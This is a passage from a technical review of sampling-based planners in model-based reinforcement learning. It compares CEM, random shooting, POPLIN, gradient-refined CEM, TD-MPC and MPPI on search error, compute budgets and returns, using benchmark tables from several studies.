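| Half-cheetah | 6 | 191 ± 21 | 4,205 ± 789 | 4,651 ± 1,089 | 12,228 ± 5,653 |
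| Walker | 6 | −2,060 ± 228 | 283 ± 502 | −105 ± 250 | 597 ± 479 |
| Reaching | 7 | −108 ± 5 | −48 ± 44 | −28 ± 25 | −29 ± 25 |
| Pushing | 7 | −146 ± 3 | −53 ± 24 | −56 ± 24 | −56 ± 23 |
| Ant | 8 | 536 ± 37 | 1,166 ± 227 | 1,148 ± 438 | 2,330 ± 321 |

Random shooting does about as well as CEM when each step has one action value, but falls far behind when there are three or more. On the ant, a four-legged robot, random shooting earns a return of 536, barely above the 478 from completely random actions. This agrees with the theory, in which the closest of several thousand random samples becomes less useful as D grows.

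Dimension doesn't explain everything, however. Wang and Ba tested two versions of a swimming robot. Random shooting earned 22 and CEM 326 on one version, but 27 and 30 on the other. The random-shooting agent may also have used a different kind of model from PETS, and each agent collected its own data. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Searching from a policy's proposals

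POPLIN trains a policy network on the planner's past decisions and uses it to guide later searches. In POPLIN-A, the policy proposes an action at each predicted state. CEM adds noise to the proposed sequence and searches for noise that raises the predicted return. In POPLIN-P, CEM adds the noise to the policy's weights instead, so each candidate is a slightly different policy.

POPLIN-A helps on some of the easier tasks, such as the acrobot, but does no better than PETS on the ant and only slightly better on the half-cheetah. One likely reason is that the policy imitates the planner. If CEM keeps missing a good gait, the policy learns the gait that CEM found and proposes it again. Starting from that proposal saves iterations but doesn't help CEM find a different gait.

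POPLIN-P gets twice as much reward as PETS on the ant and almost three times as much on the half-cheetah, though its half-cheetah results varied greatly between runs. Changing its policy's weights alters many actions in a coordinated way, and iCEM's time-correlated noise has the same advantage.

The number of values to search is a poor guide to difficulty here. POPLIN-P searches over network weights, which usually far outnumber the actions in a plan. It did even better with a separate weight change for each time step than with one change for the whole plan, although separate changes multiply the number of values again. A larger search space can be easier to search if more of its random directions lead to sensible behaviour.

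Wang and Ba also varied the number of candidates per iteration from 100 to 2,000. More candidates improved the performance of POPLIN-P but not of PETS or POPLIN-A. PETS may have failed to improve because it was already finding nearly the best plans under its model, because it found better-scoring plans that did no better in the real environment, or because the extra candidates did not improve the search.

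Wang and Ba favour the last explanation. They projected the candidates onto two dimensions and plotted them over the predicted return. The cloud of PETS candidates stayed almost where it started from one iteration to the next, although regions with higher predicted return were visible nearby. POPLIN-P's candidates moved towards those regions. (A two-dimensional picture of such long sequences can mislead, since most of the movement might be in directions that the projection leaves out.)

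The calculation for a shared linear slope shows how this can happen. At D = 114 and with unlimited candidates, five CEM iterations move the mean of each action value by only about 0.8 initial standard deviations. More candidates make the estimated direction more accurate but don't move the search much farther. POPLIN-P's improvement with the same kind of model also makes it less likely that PETS was already near the optimum. However, the models were trained on different data, so the size of the improvement doesn't measure the search error.

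### Adding gradient steps

A learned model is a neural network, so a planner can differentiate the predicted return with respect to every action. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, built this into CEM. Their planner, GradCEM, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the Gaussian.
2. Move every candidate one step along the gradient of its predicted return.
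3. Score the moved candidates and refit the Gaussian to the best ones.
4. Keep those best candidates, replace the others with new samples, and repeat from step 2.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues first tested it on a toy problem with exact dynamics and gradients, so learning played no part. The agent pushes a point mass past a soft obstacle towards a region of high reward, in a space of 2 to 20 dimensions. Each planner used 20 candidates and ten iterations, and the CEM-based planners refit to four elites. Over 50 runs per setting, plain CEM's reward dropped significantly as the number of dimensions increased. They attribute this to CEM getting only one number from each rollout, whereas the gradient provides one for each action value.

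This test is especially hard for CEM, though, because it uses only four elites. The average of four elites has a random error of about 0.5σ in each coordinate. If 20 coordinates matter equally, the progress per iteration is only about 0.3σ in each, even for a plan one step long. PlaNet's 100 elites reduce the random error to 0.1σ. The comparison also gives both planners the same number of candidates and iterations, but GradCEM does roughly four times as much computation per candidate if a gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations, as Homburger and colleagues estimate.

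The toy problem also shows a weakness of gradients. With several hard obstacles in two dimensions, the return changes abruptly at each contact, and a planner that used only gradients got stuck. Combining gradients with CEM found better plans because new samples could land on the other side of an obstacle.

The results with learned models are less clear. Bharadhwaj and colleagues replaced the planner in PlaNet and trained agents on six tasks with three random seeds each. The new planner did significantly better on the half-cheetah and the pendulum, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.019. On the other four tasks, including the walker, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. A Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008, which only the half-cheetah result meets.

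The improvement on the pendulum is also hard to explain by search alone. The pendulum's action is one-dimensional, and random shooting does about as well as CEM on this task in Wang and Ba's results. A better search may have helped mainly by collecting useful data earlier in training.

*CEM-GD* reduces computation by applying gradients to only one candidate. Its first planning call in an episode scores 15,000 samples. After that, each call draws 50 samples around the previous plan, takes the best one, and improves it with up to ten gradient steps. For each gradient step, the planner tries up to eight step sizes and accepts one only if the predicted return rises.

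The large first search determines which local optimum the gradient steps refine. In a toy navigation task, an agent could pass above or below a barrier, and the route below was shorter. With 50 initial samples the agent often took the longer route, and adding initial samples made it take the shorter one more often. Later calls always used 50 samples, so a poor initial choice could persist through the warm starts.

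On the half-cheetah and the humanoid, raising plain CEM's budget from 500 to 5,000 samples improved its reward, but CEM-GD still did better with 50 samples. All plans covered 45 steps, so D was 270 for the half-cheetah and 765 for the humanoid. Both CEM budgets used 100 candidates per iteration, but the larger one ran 50 iterations instead of five, so the gain is evidence about the effect of more iterations rather than larger batches. On the shared slope at D = 270, with 10% elites and unlimited samples, five iterations move each mean by 0.5σ and 50 iterations move it by 5.1σ.

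This fits Wang and Ba's finding that PETS gains nothing from larger batches. When many action values matter, CEM seems to need more rounds of refitting before it needs more candidates per round. (In PlaNet's simulator test on the cheetah, at D = 72, both tended to help.)

More iterations are also the expensive way to enlarge the budget, as the running times for the half-cheetah show.

| Planner | Iterations × candidates | Seconds |
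|---|---|---|
| CEM, 50 samples | 5 × 10 | 0.36 |
| CEM, 500 samples | 5 × 100 | 0.39 |
| CEM, 5,000 samples | 50 × 100 | 3.38 |
| CEM-GD, 50 samples | plus gradient steps | 2.63 |

Using ten times as many candidates takes 8% longer because the computer scores them in parallel, but running ten times as many iterations takes almost nine times as long because they run one after another. The table also shows that CEM-GD's sample count of 50 understates its computing time, since its gradient steps make it nearly seven times slower than CEM with 500 samples. It is still 22% faster than CEM with 5,000 samples and earns more reward, so plain CEM missed reward that another planner could have earned in the same computing time.

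It is less certain how much of that reward reflects search error. Every planner started with a model trained on 500 random rollouts, but the scores are the highest rewards the agents reached after 1,200 training iterations. If the models kept learning from the agents' own experience, the planners would have ended up with different models. Scoring by the highest reward also favours planners whose rewards vary a lot.

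### How TD-MPC plans only a few steps ahead

The terminal value Q lets TD-MPC plan only five steps ahead and TD-MPC2 three, compared with 45 in CEM-GD's tests. Hansen and colleagues train Q by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$Q(z_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q\bigl(z_{t+1},\pi(z_{t+1})\bigr)$$

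Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of Q, and π is the learned policy. Information about a distant reward spreads backwards through these updates during training, so the planner's rollout doesn't have to reach that reward.

The target uses the policy's next action instead of the planner's, because running the planner for every training example would take too much computation. Q therefore estimates the return the agent would get by following its policy after the plan ends. But the agent replans at every step, so if planning is better than the policy, Q underestimates the agent's actual return. The planner may therefore score states too low where planning is especially useful, which causes truncation error even when Q predicts the policy's return perfectly.

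The effect of an inaccurate Q on a plan is easy to bound. Suppose the model and rewards are exact, and Q is never off by more than ε from the best return available after the plan. Each candidate's score is then off by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. The chosen plan might be overrated by that amount and the best plan underrated by it, so the loss from choosing the wrong one is at most

$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon .$$

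With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.94ε for three steps, 1.77ε for twelve and 0.73ε for a hundred. Lengthening the plan from three steps to twelve therefore gives almost no protection against errors in Q. An error that is the same for all candidates does no harm, since it leaves their order unchanged. Three-step planning works in TD-MPC2 only if Q ranks the end states well. But a three-step plan for the simulated dog has 114 dimensions to search, compared with 456 for a twelve-step plan, and the model's errors have less time to build up.

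In the TD-MPC paper, Hansen and colleagues tested the same kind of planner without a terminal value, using the exact simulator, a ten-step horizon, 200 candidates and four iterations. It did well on locomotion tasks, where moving forward is rewarded immediately, but tended to fail when rewards were sparse. It also had fewer samples than TD-MPC and no policy, so the missing terminal value was not the only difference. But if no reward can be reached within ten steps, every candidate scores the same, and a larger search wouldn't change that.

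### What the policy's candidates contribute

The policy also supplies about 5% of TD-MPC's candidates. Good proposals can change the search quickly, and poor ones do little harm because they don't make it into the 64 elites.

Suppose 24 of the elites come from the policy and each scores 4 points higher than each of the other 40. With weights exp(0.5φ), each policy candidate has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of each other elite. The policy candidates together hold 82% of the weight, so the mean moves most of the way to the policy's plan in one iteration. On the shared slope at D = 114, ordinary CEM would move each value by only 0.16σ.

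Hansen and colleagues train TD-MPC's policy to maximise Q by following Q's gradient with respect to the action, rather than to imitate the planner as POPLIN does. The sampling planner never differentiates the model, but some of its candidates come from this gradient-trained policy. This may be part of why a few thousand samples are enough for the dog.

Other systems centre the search on the policy's proposal. *PILOT* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, sets CEM's initial mean to the proposal of a vision-language-action policy (a network that maps images and instructions to robot actions). CEM can then move away if the world model predicts a lower cost elsewhere, so a policy that is unreliable by itself can still help. But CEM's range is limited once its distribution has narrowed, so a bad starting point could do more harm than a few bad candidates in TD-MPC's batch.

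### Changing the planner after training

Hansen and colleagues also took fully trained TD-MPC agents and varied either the horizon or the number of iterations, keeping the other at its default. The world model, Q-function and policy stayed the same, so this test avoids the main weakness of whole-agent comparisons.

On a walking task for a four-legged robot with 12-dimensional actions, more planning generally led to higher return, but using fewer iterations could halve the planning computation with no drop in performance. The amount of planning mattered much less on simple tasks such as cart-pole than on tasks with complex dynamics.

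Thanks to the warm start, an action can get up to 15 iterations, spread over five planning calls, before the agent executes it. The policy's candidates can also supply a good plan immediately. The result for iterations therefore doesn't mean that three iterations find nearly the best plan. Without the warm start and the policy's candidates, a planner might need many more iterations to reach the same return.

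TD-MPC trains its model on rollouts as long as the planning horizon, so an agent trained with a five-step horizon relies on predictions it wasn't directly trained to make when it plans further ahead. If return falls at longer horizons, the cause could be errors in these predictions or the larger search space.

Both TD-MPC systems run extra iterations for the dog and the humanoid, which suggests that Hansen and colleagues found large bodies harder to plan for. On the shared slope, each mean for the dog (D = 114) moves 0.98σ in six iterations and 1.30σ in eight. For the four-legged robot, which has D = 36 under TD-MPC2's horizon, each mean moves 1.7σ in six iterations. The dog would need about 11 iterations to match that, so the two extra iterations close less than half of the gap.

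### Acting without the planner

The simplest way to reduce computation is to skip planning and execute the policy's action directly. Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC's policy generally does worse than the full planner, and the difference tends to be larger on tasks with many action dimensions, such as the two with the four-legged robot. Wang and Ba report the same tendency for POPLIN, whose policy alone was almost as bad as acting at random on the ant and the walker.

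These differences are lower bounds on how far the *policy* falls short of optimal. They show that sampling improves on the policy, but not how far the sampled plans are from optimal. A large gain from planning may mean only that the policy is weak.

Hansen and colleagues compared choices of actor for TD-MPC2 on three of the hardest tasks: making the dog run, making a humanoid walk, and picking up varied objects with a robot arm. They conclude that all their design choices contribute meaningfully to performance. The agents learned online in these tasks, so the choice of actor also affected the training data.

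The TD-MPC2 paper also reports the ablations for agents that learned 80 tasks from a fixed dataset, where the actor could not change the data. The relative importance of the design choices was consistent across the two settings. If this holds for the choice of actor, planning helps TD-MPC2 by choosing better actions as well as by collecting better data.

Sometimes planning adds little to the policy, and we can't tell why from the return alone. Suppose the policy's plan scores 100 under the model, TD-MPC's planner finds one that scores 101, and the two earn the same real return. If the best plan scores 102, the policy is already close to optimal under the model, and no planner could do much better. If the best plan scores 130, the search has missed a much better plan.

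The second case is quite possible in TD-MPC, because the policy's candidates can dominate the elites. The mean then settles near the policy's plan and the spread shrinks around it, so the planner would return small variations on that plan even if a very different one scored much higher.

The gain may also be small even when the search succeeds. If the planner finds a plan that scores 130 and the agent still earns no more than with the policy, the model or Q has overestimated the plan's value. More search wouldn't help and could do harm. Tests on frozen TD-MPC2 checkpoints can tell these cases apart by comparing both model scores and returns from the same states, with a stronger planner as the reference.

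TD-MPC also loses some of the gain because it samples its final action. The sampling distribution has a standard deviation of at least 0.05 even late in training, so the executed action can score lower than the policy's best candidate, even though that candidate was in the planner's batch.

Finally, a good policy may already have learned what planning could add. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* used a learned policy to propose plans for challenging locomotion tasks. Planning significantly improved performance and data efficiency over model-free methods, although these were strong competitors when well tuned. The paper also trained compact policies that reproduced the planner's behaviour effectively. The same planner would add little to such a policy, but the policy would also miss any good plans that the planner had consistently missed.

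## Search error measured in frozen TD-MPC2 models

*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) separates search from learning by freezing trained models and changing only the planner. The main test covers 52 TD-MPC2 checkpoints, each the saved weights of one trained agent. A smaller test, on models built from a different agent, measures how a single wrong choice of elites affects the rest of a CEM search.

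### One set of elites replaced

When the model ranks plans incorrectly, CEM may select the wrong elites, which move the sampling distribution away from good plans. CEM may also select the wrong plan at the end.

Suppose a plan consists of a single action value, capped at 1, and the best value is 1. The model scores 1 correctly but ranks all the other values in reverse order. CEM draws 256 candidates from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35, and moves any value above 1 down to 1. There is a 58% chance that no candidate reaches 1. If none does, the 32 elites are the lowest candidates, and the next Gaussian has a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The best action is now more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so CEM will almost certainly never sample it, although the model would give it the top score. If the elites had been the 32 truly best candidates, the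 new mean would be +0.58, and the next batch would have a 44% chance of containing the best action.

Cai and colleagues measured this effect on a walking robot and the half-cheetah. For each task, they trained six agents with Dreamer, which trains a policy on the predictions of a latent world model. They then froze the agents and fitted a separate prediction model to each one's internal representation. Each candidate plan had 15 steps of six action values, so D = 90. CEM ran four iterations with 256 candidates and 32 elites, starting from four saved states per agent. It minimized the distance from a target motion instead of using the task's usual reward.

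The experiment executed all 256 candidates from the first batch in the simulator, starting each from the same saved state, and recorded their real costs. The search then continued in two branches. One branch refit its Gaussian to the 32 candidates that the model ranked best, and the other to the 32 with the lowest real cost. After this refit, both branches used the same model to score candidates and choose the final plan, with matching random draws.

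Replacing that one set of elites lowered the real cost of the final plan for all 12 agents. The average reduction was 0.33 on the walker and 0.77 on the cheetah, where 1 is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real cost in the first batch. Cai and colleagues had used six of the agents to choose among four types of prediction model, though without looking at this outcome. The cost also fell for all of the other six, which would happen by chance once in 64 times. In several of those six, the branch with the true elites was worse after the next iteration and better only at the end.

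Some benefit was to be expected because the true elites are better plans. The prediction models also ranked candidates poorly. Averaged over the four model types, they ordered 50.3% of candidate pairs correctly in the walker's last batch and 52.3% in the cheetah's, compared with 50% for guessing. A more accurate model would select better elites, so replacing them with the true ones would help less.

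Poor batches may have added to the problem on the walker. Cai and colleagues had each type of model rescore the batches that the other types' searches had produced, and compared the resulting refit with the true one. On the cheetah, the choice of scoring model accounted for 66% of the variation in the mismatch, and the search that produced the batch for only 10%. On the walker the shares were 29% and 32%. (The rest depended on the particular pairing.)

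An agent can't replace its elites in this way, because it would have to execute every candidate first. It can only search more thoroughly for plans that the model scores highly, which reduces search error but not ranking error.

### Two ways to spend 993 units

The main test measures whether gradient steps reduce search error more than extra samples do. It uses 52 models, covering 32 tasks, from the 300-odd checkpoints that Hansen and colleagues released. Planning with each model looks three steps ahead and adds a terminal value. Both planners are versions of CEM. They start each call from the learned policy's proposed sequence, run four iterations with 32 elites, and return the best sequence they have scored.

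The planner with refinement does the following in each iteration:

1. Draw and score 192 candidates.
2. Copy the eight best.
3. Move each copy two steps along the gradient of the model's score.
4. Score the moved copies and add them to the batch, which now has 200 entries.
5. Refit the Gaussian to the best 32.

GradCEM moves every candidate and CEM-GD only one, so this planner lies between those earlier hybrids. With g as the gradient of the predicted cost, one step changes a copied sequence v by

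$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha\sqrt D\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

and then moves any value outside the action limits back to the nearest limit. The factor √D makes the typical change per action value equal to α, whatever the length of the sequence. A step can overshoot and make a copy worse, but the originals stay in the batch, so a bad copy does little harm.

To compare the planners fairly, Cai and colleagues count one unit for scoring a candidate and three for a gradient: one for the forward pass through the model and two for the backward pass. Two gradient steps and a final score cost 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 units per copy, or 56 for eight copies. With one more unit for scoring the policy's sequence, a planning call costs

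$$1+4\,(192+56)=993.$$

The planner without refinement spends the same 993 units on 248 candidates per iteration.

The two planners therefore differ in how they use 224 units, less than a quarter of the budget. Plain CEM uses them for larger batches. Earlier results on PETS and CEM-GD suggest that larger batches help less than more iterations when many action values matter. The 991 units would have been enough for five iterations of 198 candidates, so the test may understate what plain CEM can do with this budget.

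### Ten checkpoints gain and forty-two do not

Before the main comparison, Cai and colleagues sorted the checkpoints by model gain, which is how much better the model scores the refined planner's sequence than the sequence from plain CEM with 256 candidates. They averaged this gain over 320 saved states, with eight searches per state. Ten checkpoints had a model gain above 0.1.

On those ten, refinement raised the return by an average of 67.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.9 to 103.6). On the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points (interval −2.9 to 3.4). Across all 52, the average gain was about 13 points on a scale with a maximum of 1,000.

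The table shows ten individual checkpoints. The seed number distinguishes agents trained on the same task, and the last column gives the change in return with its standard error over 32 episodes.

| Task | Seed | D | Model gain | Return, CEM | Return, refinement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog run | 2 | 114 | 0.58 | 599 | 762 | +162.9 ± 17.8 |
| Dog run | 3 | 114 | 0.57 | 830 | 865 | +34.7 ± 10.4 |
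| Dog stand | 1 | 114 | 0.04 | 929 | 915 | −13.6 ± 11.4 |
| Humanoid run | 1 | 63 | 0.52 | 490 | 616 | +126.0 ± 35.0 |
| Humanoid run | 2 | 63 | 0.24 | 591 | 654 | +63.6 ± 26.3 |
| Quadruped run | 1 | 36 | 0.06 | 946 | 954 | +8.1 ± 5.6 |
| Cheetah run backwards | 1 | 18 | 0.03 | 755 | 772 | +17.5 ± 1.6 |
| Fish swim | 1 | 15 | 0.14 | 822 | 822 | +0.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hopper hop | 2 | 12 | 0.04 | 568 | 584 | +16.0 ± 9.5 |
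| Hopper hop | 3 | 12 | 0.04 | 456 | 415 | −40.8 ± 23.9 |

On the first dog, plain CEM's return was at least 163 points lower than the same model could have achieved with the same planning budget.

The average of 67.8 is less certain than its interval suggests. The ten checkpoints cover only seven tasks, and three of the checkpoints come from training a simulated dog to run. Cai and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.1 after seeing earlier results on 28 of the 52 checkpoints. The six checkpoints from those 28 gained 79 points on average, while the four from the later batch gained 50.

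The near-zero change on the other 42 is only weak evidence that plain CEM searched well there, because both planners start from the same policy proposal and sample the same way, and the gradient steps are short.

### A better score without a better return

Model gain was positive on 51 of the 52 checkpoints, so plain CEM nearly always missed plans that the model scores higher. Return rose by more than two standard errors on only 12 checkpoints, nine of which were dogs or humanoids. The only drop of more than two standard errors was 4.7 points on a walker. These counts leave out differences of 0.1 points or less. The hopper's 40.8-point loss was within 1.7 standard errors of zero, so chance could explain it.

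Many of the model gains are too small to matter. On 20 checkpoints the gain is below 0.01 per decision, which could add no more than 5 points over the 500 decisions in an episode. A gain of 0.58 could add up to 290 points. Both totals overstate the effect because successive plans overlap and count some of the same improvement twice.

The fish result needs another explanation, because a gain of 0.14 per decision could have added up to 70 points to the return, which rose by only 0.5. The two dogs in the first rows of the table had almost the same model gain, but one's return rose nearly five times as much as the other's.

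Replanning accounts for part of the difference, because the agent executes only the first of the three planned actions. Cai and colleagues tested the refined candidates by executing all three actions in the simulator and then letting the policy act for 100 decisions. On the hopper, candidates refined by gradient earned 0.84 more real discounted return than candidates improved by a local random search. In a second test, they executed only the first planned action, let an ordinary CEM planner make the next ten decisions, and used a learned estimate of the remaining return. The refined planner's first action was worth only 0.005 more than CEM's, and the interval included zero. The two tests used different comparison planners, but they suggest that the refined hopper plans were better in the simulator and that replanning would have found most of the improvement anyway.

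On the humanoid and the dog, the refined planner's first action was worth 0.066 and 0.075 more than the CEM planner's, with intervals just above zero. The CEM planner had the larger budget in this test because Cai and colleagues had not yet equalised the budgets.

Errors in the terminal value can also give a worse action a better score. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added TD-MPC2's planning procedure to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without search. Its performance fell, although its predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which benefits from search. They attribute the drop to training the value function on the policy's actions. The planner tries other actions, for which the value estimates are unreliable, and picks those that are overestimated. They address this by taking the lowest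 estimate from several value networks. Cai and colleagues' score instead averages TD-MPC2's five value networks, so a large overestimate from one network can still raise a plan's score enough for the search to favor it.

Chang and colleagues' agents used the planner to collect their training data, so the result combines the effects of search and learning. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which tested frozen models that plan from images, also reports that a larger search lowered the real cost only where search was the bottleneck.

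### Where the gradient steps help

The refined copies can improve a plan by becoming elites, which changes where CEM samples next, or one of them can become the final plan. Cai and colleagues tested each route alone on the humanoid and the dog. The estimated effect of each was positive, and using both together did better than either.

Another variant took the gradient steps only after the four iterations had finished, using the same total computation of 993 units. On the dog, this beat refinement during the search by 0.066 per decision, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.124. On the humanoid, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

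Late refinement takes at most eight gradient steps, so with the largest α that Cai and colleagues tried, 0.05, it can change an action value by about 0.4 on average, in a range from −1 to 1. Some of CEM's search error on the dog therefore comes from missing better plans close to the one it returns. CEM stops before reaching even the nearest peak of the model's score. This fits the theory, in which four iterations at D = 114 move each mean by only about 0.6 initial standard deviations, with a random error of nearly 0.2 per iteration from using 32 elites.

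Gradient steps can also be too long. On the humanoid, one step with α = 0.02 improved the candidates' predicted score by 0.40 on average, while one with α = 0.05 worsened it by 0.13. So if longer steps lower the return, overshooting is as likely a cause as errors in the model.

### How much depends on the settings

Much of the gain depends on the initial standard deviation of the search. With the value tuned for plain CEM, the refined planner gained 44.9 points on the ten checkpoints. Tuning its initial standard deviation and step size together raised the gain to 67.8. On humanoid stand, the result changed from a loss of 106.7 points to a gain of 60.2. This difference of 166.9 points is larger than the effect of switching planners on any checkpoint.

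Cai and colleagues also tuned plain CEM's initial standard deviation, using the same six values, but for refinement they could combine those values with five step sizes. Refinement therefore had 30 possible settings, while plain CEM had six. They tuned on eight episodes and tested on 32 others, which prevents a lucky setting from directly inflating the result. Still, trying more settings makes it more likely that one will suit the task.

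The best settings were often at the edge of the tested range. Seven of the ten checkpoints used the largest step size, and five used the largest initial standard deviation, 2. Actions run from −1 to 1, so with a Gaussian of that spread centred on 0, about 62% of the first samples are exactly at a limit. Larger steps or wider sampling might have improved the planner further, so 67.8 is a lower bound for this reason too.

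Model gain needs no real episodes beyond the saved states, so it would be valuable if it predicted where search falls short. On the first 28 checkpoints, the rank correlation between model gain and the improvement in return was 0.82. Cai and colleagues then fixed their predictions in advance for 24 new checkpoints, and the correlation fell to 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A cruder rule, which predicted that return would rise by more than 10 points wherever model gain was above 0.1, did slightly better. It was right on 22 of the 24 checkpoints, while predicting no such rise anywhere would have been right on 20. Most of the new checkpoints had tiny model gains and changes in return close to zero, so their order was probably mostly noise. The correlation across all 52 checkpoints was 0.51, but this final comparison reuses checkpoints that Cai and colleagues had already examined.

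Refinement also takes longer than plain CEM for the same number of planning units. On one graphics processor, the median decision took 8 milliseconds with plain CEM and 41 with refinement, because the gradient steps have to run one after another. When 32 episodes ran together, the times were closer, at about 25 and 41 milliseconds. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of iterations, plain CEM could run about 20 iterations in 41 milliseconds. On the theory section's shared slope at D = 114, 20 iterations would move each mean by about 3 standard deviations instead of 0.6. Nobody has tested whether refinement would keep its lead if both methods had equal time.

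### Dimension or body

The gains were largest on the bodies with the most action values (D). Averaged by task, refinement added 81 points on the humanoid (D = 63), 33 on the dog (D = 114), and almost nothing on the quadruped (D = 36).

These figures cannot show that dimension is the cause. Every checkpoint plans three steps ahead, so D depends only on the body, and the dog and hopper differ in balance, ground contacts and the quality of the learned policy as well as in number of joints. Only two bodies have D above 36, and the dog gained less than the humanoid although its D is almost twice as large. When Cai and colleagues controlled for dimension, the correlation between model gain and return fell from 0.51 to 0.24, and controlling for the type of task reduced it to 0.23.

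The quadruped also had less room for improvement than the dog. It already scored between 946 and 974 out of 1,000 with plain CEM, so no planner could have added more than 54 points. The dog scored about 930 at standing and trotting, and between 599 and 830 at running, where most of its gain occurred.

A better test would change the number of values while keeping the body and the model the same. Wang, Darrell and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control*, using a frozen model that predicts what a person sees while moving. A direct search over joint movements chooses eight actions of 48 values each, so D = 384. In their alternative, CEM chooses only eight numbers, which give the image positions that the pelvis, head and hands should reach, and a learned policy converts these into joint movements. The final pose was 3.8 times closer to the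 goal with this alternative.

CEM had only 64 candidates per iteration and at most six iterations, which is very few for a search over 384 values. The policy had also learned how people walk and reach, so even a random choice of the eight numbers would produce a plausible movement. The improvement therefore comes from both the smaller search and the better proposals.

### From CEM to the native planner

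TD-MPC2 normally plans with its own MPPI variant. Cai and colleagues' CEM uses a quarter to a third of that planner's budget and starts from the policy each time, without a warm start. The native planner could have a smaller search error. The comparison doesn't include its return on these 52 checkpoints, which would be a useful reference.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compares the native planner with a much smaller search on trained TD-MPC2 models. The smaller search takes five action sequences from the policy, updates each with one gradient step, and executes the first action of the best sequence. The table gives average returns over three agents per task.

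| Task | D | Policy alone | Five candidates with gradients | Native MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 3 | 551 | 590 | 595 |
| Hopper hop | 12 | 383 | 307 | 493 |
| Fish swim | 15 | 645 | 764 | 786 |
| Humanoid run | 63 | 65 | 110 | 344 |
| Humanoid walk | 63 | 142 | 338 | 899 |
| Dog run | 114 | 89 | 115 | 358 |
| Dog walk | 114 | 298 | 389 | 933 |

The five-candidate planner nearly matched MPPI on the acrobot and fish tasks but scored more than 500 points lower on the walking humanoid and dog, so gradients cannot replace a broad search when the starting proposals are poor. The five-candidate planner also subtracts a penalty for uncertain values, but adding the same penalty to MPPI only changed its average on this set of tasks from 657 to 652.

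The large gaps again coincide with many action values, but a second experiment suggests that the policy is the main reason. Spieler and Behnke repeated the swap on BMPC, a version of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns to imitate the planner. On dog walk, where D is still 114, the policy alone now scored 930, the five-candidate planner 946 and MPPI 937. A very small search can therefore work well on a long plan if the policy gives it a good starting point.

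On the BMPC models, the small planner scored higher than native MPPI on all eight tasks in this set, by 3 to 25 points and by 14 on average. With only three agents per task, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction suggests that MPPI misses a little return even with a good policy. The 14-point average is a lower bound on that missed return, and only for BMPC models. Neither study compares native MPPI with a stronger planner on TD-MPC2's own models, where the policy is weaker and search has more room to improve on it.

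Both studies also plan only three steps ahead on most of these models and use a terminal value to estimate later rewards, so the gap could be quite different at longer horizons or without a terminal value.

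## Planners compared on image goals: DINO-WM and its successors

Planners with image goals usually have neither the learned policy nor the terminal value that TD-MPC2's planner uses. They typically start from a Gaussian centred on zero and search using only the world model and the distance to the goal. Their models learn from a fixed dataset, so researchers can compare several planners on the same frozen model.

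### A cost that counts only the last state

DINOv2 divides a camera image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. DINO-WM's cost is the mean squared difference between the 75,264 numbers predicted for the end of a plan and those of the goal image. The plan's intermediate states don't affect the cost.

Suppose an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal behind a wall. One plan takes the door, while another heads straight for the goal and stops at the wall. The table gives made-up distances to the goal after each of five model steps.

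| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Squared distance at the end | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Straight at the wall | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 37 |

The plan that goes through the door has the lower final-state cost, but the plan that gets stuck has the lower cost when summed over all steps. With the final-state cost, the planner can choose a detour, but only if the rollout covers all of it. If no candidate in the first batch gets through the door, the lowest-cost candidates are those that stop at the wall, and CEM refits its Gaussian to them.

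The distance itself can also mislead the planner, even when the predictions are perfect. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove this in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* by multiplying every latent state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the world model to match. The predictions stay exactly as accurate, but the distances change, so accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two plans ends closer to the goal. For example, if two goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2) relative to the current state, the first is nearer. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves that goal to (10, 0), which makes the second nearer.

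### CEM against gradient descent in DINO-WM

Zhou and colleagues compared CEM with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every action in a plan slightly to lower the cost. In the first two rows of the table, the agent executes the whole plan without replanning. In the third, it replans with CEM from each new observation. In PointMaze, the agent steers a ball through a maze by applying forces to it. Wall has two rooms joined by a door.

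| Planner | PointMaze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one plan | 22% | 28% | – |
| CEM, one plan | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| CEM, replanning | 98% | 90% | 96% |

CEM beats gradient descent by 58 points on both PointMaze and Push-T, a gap far too large to be chance with 50 start and goal pairs per task. Gradient descent therefore falls at least 58 points short of optimal planning on these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how far CEM falls short.

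Gradient descent might be expected to struggle on Push-T because, if the current plan never touches the block, a small change to any action still leaves the block where it is. The true gradient then contains no information about how to move the block, but a batch of random plans may include some that hit it.

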